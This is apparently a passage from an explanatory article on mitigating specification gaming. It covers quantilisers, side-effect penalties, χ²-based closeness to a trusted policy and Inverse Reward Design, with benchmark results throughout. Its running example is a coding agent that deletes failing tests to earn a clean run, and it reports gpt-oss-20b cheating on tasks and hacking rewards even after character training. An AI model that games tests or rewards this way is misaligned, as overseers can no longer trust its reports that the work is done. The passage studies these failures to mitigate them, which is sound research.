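The best of these settings is q = 0.2, but a designer who doesn't know about the harmful plan can't tell, because the proxy score keeps rising as q gets smaller. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

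### When does the bound fail?

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that some quantiliser has a worst case at least as good as any other rule's if the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. This guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit.

For example, if another plan in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 100, the harm and the benefit cancel out, and ordinary behaviour has an average net harm of zero. But the score might rank the harmful plan near the top and the beneficial one near the bottom. A 0.1-quantiliser would then keep the harmful plan and discard the beneficial one. Its average net harm would be 1, even though ten times the average for ordinary behaviour is still zero.

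Long tasks cause a different problem. If a 0.1-quantiliser chooses each step separately, an unusual step can become ten times as likely, and an unusual series of three steps 1,000 times as likely. Applying the rule once to the whole plan restores the tenfold limit, but an agent that runs 200 commands then gains only about as much from selection as it would from making ten attempts at the whole task and keeping the best.

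The quantiliser is also only as good as its base distribution. MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce deaths from cancer and could do so by making another fatal disease more common. People trying to cure cancer almost never propose this, so a quantiliser based on their behaviour would almost never do it.

However, people almost never find a cure either. If one human plan in a million would work, a 0.1-quantiliser chooses a working plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need a q of two in a million, and the bound would then allow expected harm up to 500,000 times that of an ordinary human plan. The rule therefore works best for tasks that people can already do, where a somewhat better result than usual is useful.

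MIRI suggests that a quantiliser, unlike a satisficer, would not be inclined to build a maximiser, because doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* replies that a quantiliser has no special reason to pass on its own rule to the agents it builds. Both points can be right. The bound makes building a maximiser at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This is reassuring if that distribution describes people who are very unlikely to build one, such as accountants, but much less so if it describes AI researchers.

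### How have quantilisers done in tests?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small grid world with one, two or four goal tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and one faulty tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary RL agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilising agent observed a similar reward but earned a much higher true one, though its results varied much more. With four goal tiles, an agent that divided its time equally among the five high-scoring tiles would earn an average true reward of 0.72.

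Carey used three more complex games, each with a proxy that can be gamed. In one, a car has to reach a finishing line on a hill but earns its proxy reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, but its proxy measures how far it leans. The third is a pinball game in which the agent can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the human games with the best proxy scores.

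In all three games, the quantilisers did better on the true goal than RL agents that maximised the proxy. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperformed the baselines, but in two of the three games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than one baseline, plain imitation of all the human games. A 0.01-quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game. In pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied, a 0.01-quantiliser would have had about four of the 380 human games to learn from, so lack of data may explain part of the result.

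A developer can build a quantiliser from a language model without further training by having the model write 1,000 answers, ranking them, and picking one of the best 100 at random. No answer is then more than ten times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, because the best of ten answers can be harmful only if at least one of the ten is. Training a model to behave like this on its own is harder, and a reply on Forethought's newsletter calls that an open problem.

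### Penalising side effects

Another proposal lowers the agent's score for every change it makes to the world beyond its task. Unlike a list of bans, such a penalty could in principle deter harms that nobody foresaw.

The difficulty is measuring change. If the penalty compares the world with how it would have been without the agent, it also counts the full cauldron as a change, so an agent could lower its penalty by emptying the cauldron after somebody had checked it. If the penalty is too heavy, doing nothing becomes the best plan. In 2016 Arbital described the problem as open because nobody knew a formula that plausibly captured what people mean by low impact. It added that some extreme solutions don't have a large impact, so even a good penalty would miss them.

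Two recent benchmarks measure side effects in language-model agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. This damage is easier to miss because the user sees that the task is done.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 tasks that involve editing shared records, and it counts side effects, meaning any change the user did not authorise. An ordinary benchmark needs to specify only the intended result. To count side effects, the designers also had to specify which records and fields the agent may edit, whether it may notify anyone, and whether a related record in another program is part of the request. These permissions depend on the state of the records as well as the wording of the request. A penalty for side effects in training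 would need the same information for every task.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers already penalise language models for moving away from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, but this can fail if the reward has heavy tails. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a stronger penalty with a guarantee.

It starts from a trusted policy, such as a model of typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under this policy. For example, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. The correlation breaks down when an optimised agent does things that the trusted policy hardly ever does, such as stopping permanently on a slip road.

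The proposed penalty compares *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, while the usual penalty compares only the choices made in a given situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent gave slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, so its individual actions looked almost the same. But the small differences added up, and the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

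The penalty also uses *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, which penalizes behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the trusted policy does something once in 1,000 times and the trained agent does it once in 10. The KL divergence is about 0.37 and the χ² divergence about 9.8. If the trusted policy did it once in a million times, KL would rise to about 1.06 and χ² to about 10,000. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence fell almost to zero, the χ² divergence would rise from 25,000 to 25 million.

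The main theorem gives a minimum for the true reward. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and the agent raises the proxy by 0.9 with a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the agent raises the proxy by 1.1 but χ² rises to 4, the minimum falls to about −0.13, and the true reward may have dropped. Designers who know the correlation can therefore stop while the minimum is still positive. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a positive minimum exists.

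The researchers tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, for some of the agents they trained.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
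| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent performed far worse than the trusted policy. Agents trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy beat the trusted policy every time. In the traffic and insulin tasks, they achieved about 85 percent of the gain that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic task they achieved only about 11 percent, because a much better policy has to behave quite differently from the trusted one.

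These figures somewhat overstate the benefit a developer could expect, because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which can't be picked this way without seeing the true reward. The χ² penalty on occupancy seems less sensitive to this choice. For chatbots that give a single answer, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing answers, so the only gain came from replacing KL with χ², and it was small. Agents that take many steps should benefit more, but the study didn't test a language model on such tasks.

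Stopping training early also keeps an agent near where it started, and Karwowski and colleagues showed when this is guaranteed to keep true reward from falling. They also derived a training method that gives the best worst-case result when designers know only roughly what the true reward is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar worst-case approach using Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and trains the agent against every reward function that correlates well enough with the true one.

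A related approach corrects the score instead of restraining the agent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method in which the developer subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain, then picks the answer with the highest score. This should help most when overrated answers look unusual, since an ordinary-looking shortcut would receive only a small penalty.

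### Treating the score as evidence

Under all the rules so far, the agent still pursues the proxy as its goal, but within limits. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer chooses a reward with certain training situations in mind, so the reward gives little evidence of what the designer wants in situations that never came up in training.

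*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the central assumption that designers tend to choose a proxy if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. The agent estimates how likely the designer would have been to choose this proxy under each of several possible true rewards, and updates its beliefs about which is correct. It then plans cautiously. If a robot's training environment had only grass and gravel, its reward carries no information about ice, which might be harmless or disastrous, so the robot goes round it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the agent can also ask the user about the situations it is most unsure of.

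This method can rule out an easy shortcut as well as an extreme solution. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for a test run with no failures, and it couldn't edit the tests during training. Designers who want working code and designers who want only a run with no failures would then be equally likely to choose this reward. If the agent thought the two goals equally likely before seeing the reward, it still does afterward. Once it can delete tests, doing so would satisfy only the second goal, while repairing the code would satisfy both, so a cautious agent repairs the code.

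But suppose the agent could delete tests during training and often did. The method assumes that the designer saw what the reward led to. A designer who wants working code would probably have changed the reward. Say that only 10 percent of such designers would have kept it, compared with 80 percent of those who want only a clean run. Starting from even odds, the agent now concludes with about 89 percent confidence that the designer wants only a clean run. If the designer wanted working code but didn't notice the loophole, that conclusion is wrong.

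The calculation also requires a list of possible true rewards, a prior belief about them, and a good model of how each proxy would have made the agent behave in training. These requirements are reasonable for a robot on a map but very hard to meet for a coding agent.

### What would these rules do about the deleted test?

At the start of training, the agent described earlier deletes the failing test in 20 percent of its attempts and repairs the code in 1 percent. A satisficer that keeps trying until the tests pass will nearly always accept a deletion. A 0.1-quantiliser that breaks ties at random does no better, because deletions and repairs tie for the top score. If each deletion does 1 unit of harm, ordinary behaviour does an average of 0.2 units per attempt. The bound on the quantiliser's expected harm is ten times that, or 2 units, which is more than the agent would do by deleting the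 test every time.

Staying close to the starting policy doesn't help either, since that policy already deletes tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same problem in an exact model with five possible outputs, where ordinary behaviour earns a true reward of about 0.31. Limited optimisation raised this to 0.60 or more with one proxy, but lowered it from the start with another that overrated an output close to ordinary behaviour.

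*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b often cheats on one set of simple tasks even before any training on tasks with loopholes. The study also tested *character training*, which tries to give a model stable values or rules of conduct. Character training did not prevent reward hacking when the researchers later trained the models by RL on coding tasks that allowed cheating.

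A side-effect penalty might discourage the deletion if it applies to any change to test files. But special-casing the number 9 changes about as much code as correcting the loop, so a penalty on the amount of change would be about the same for both.

| Proposal | Extreme solutions | The deleted test |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Allows them but doesn't favour them | Accepts deletion if it comes up first |
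| Quantiliser | Keeps them rare if they are rare in the base distribution | Helps only if deletion is rare in the base distribution |
| Side-effect penalty | Discourages those that change something it measures | Helps only if it protects the tests |
| Staying close or stopping early | Discourages them if the starting policy avoids them | Helps only if the starting policy seldom deletes tests |
| Inverse Reward Design | Avoids them if training never involved them | Helps if agents couldn't delete tests in training |

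Rules that rely on a base distribution can also fail when an agent sees cheats in its context. If a developer measures "ordinary behaviour" by running a model with an accepted cheat in view, as in Vaid's experiments, the model may ordinarily copy the cheat, and then neither a quantiliser nor a KL penalty will discourage it.

A better base distribution would change this. Suppose careful programmers facing a failing test repair the code 60 percent of the time and delete the test without good reason 0.1 percent of the time. A 0.5-quantiliser based on their behaviour would wrongly delete the test in at most 0.2 percent of tasks. But the developer would need a model that accurately imitates careful programmers, even on tasks they find hard, and building that model would already solve most of the problem.
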